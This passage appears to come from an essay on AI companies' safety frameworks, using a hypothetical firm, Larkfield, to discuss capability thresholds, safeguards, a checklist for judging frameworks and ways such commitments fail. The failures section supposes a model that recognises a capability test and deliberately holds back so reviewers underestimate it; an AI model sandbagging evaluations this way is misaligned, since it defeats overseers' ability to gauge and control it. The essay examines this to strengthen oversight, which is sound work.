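If none of Larkfield's models has reached the threshold, all work continues, and the original safeguard is still due on 1 June 2028 unless the board and trustees approve the change. If a model in testing has reached it, and the security holds against outsiders but not against the 120, the safeguard is not working under the text that applies, so all ordinary use of that model stops. Approving the new clause would not let that use resume, because the model stays under the old text. Larkfield would have to finish the security or persuade the board and trustees to publish an exception for that model, which would make public why the company needed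 it.

### A checklist for real frameworks

A reader can put these questions to any company's framework:

1. Is the first version public, and does anyone besides the company keep a copy?
2. Does each threshold name a test, a scoring rule and the effort testers must make? Can the test measure models well beyond the threshold? In May 2026 METR warned that its test was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have supported a threshold of 20.
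3. Does each safeguard specify whom it must stop, and by when?
4. How far is the latest text from the first one, counting changes to the test and the safeguards as well as the threshold?
5. Who has to approve a loosening, and can outsiders see the new text before it applies?
6. Was a model close to the threshold, or a safeguard late, when the company made the change?
7. If nobody makes a decision, does work stop or continue?
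8. Who checks the company's account, who chose them, and what may they not publish?

A company with good answers to the first and fourth questions deserves some credit even if its thresholds have moved a long way, because readers can at least judge the changes. If the first version is missing, the other answers matter much less.

### Failures the design would not catch

Larkfield's commitment relies on its test results. Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, lists among the limits of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Suppose one of Larkfield's models could manage 20 hours but recognised the test, held back and scored 6. The outside reviewer would rerun the same test and probably get 6 too.

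Results can also mislead when nobody cheats. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. When METR recalculated it as though the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though passing those tasks would have been a better performance. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve METR fitted to its results, which raised the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure to about 7 hours. An outside reviewer can publish these alternative estimates, which a single number can't fully reflect.

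A company and its critics may also disagree about whether a model has crossed an unchanged threshold. This happened in early November 2026 with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic already had. The wording had not changed since July, so drift triggers like Larkfield's would not have fired.

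The commitment also covers only the danger it specifies. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects task lengths to differ greatly between fields. A Larkfield model could stay below 20 hours on software tasks and still be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The commitment would not help much either if Larkfield had started with a threshold of 200 hours.

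Finally, Larkfield can abandon the commitment openly if it gives 30 days' notice, publishes the outside reviewer's opinion and wins the votes of both the board and the trustees. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, partly because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Larkfield's rules would make its retreat slower and easier to see, and the library would still have the first version. But only a law, or a contract with someone outside the company, could hold Larkfield to its commitment.
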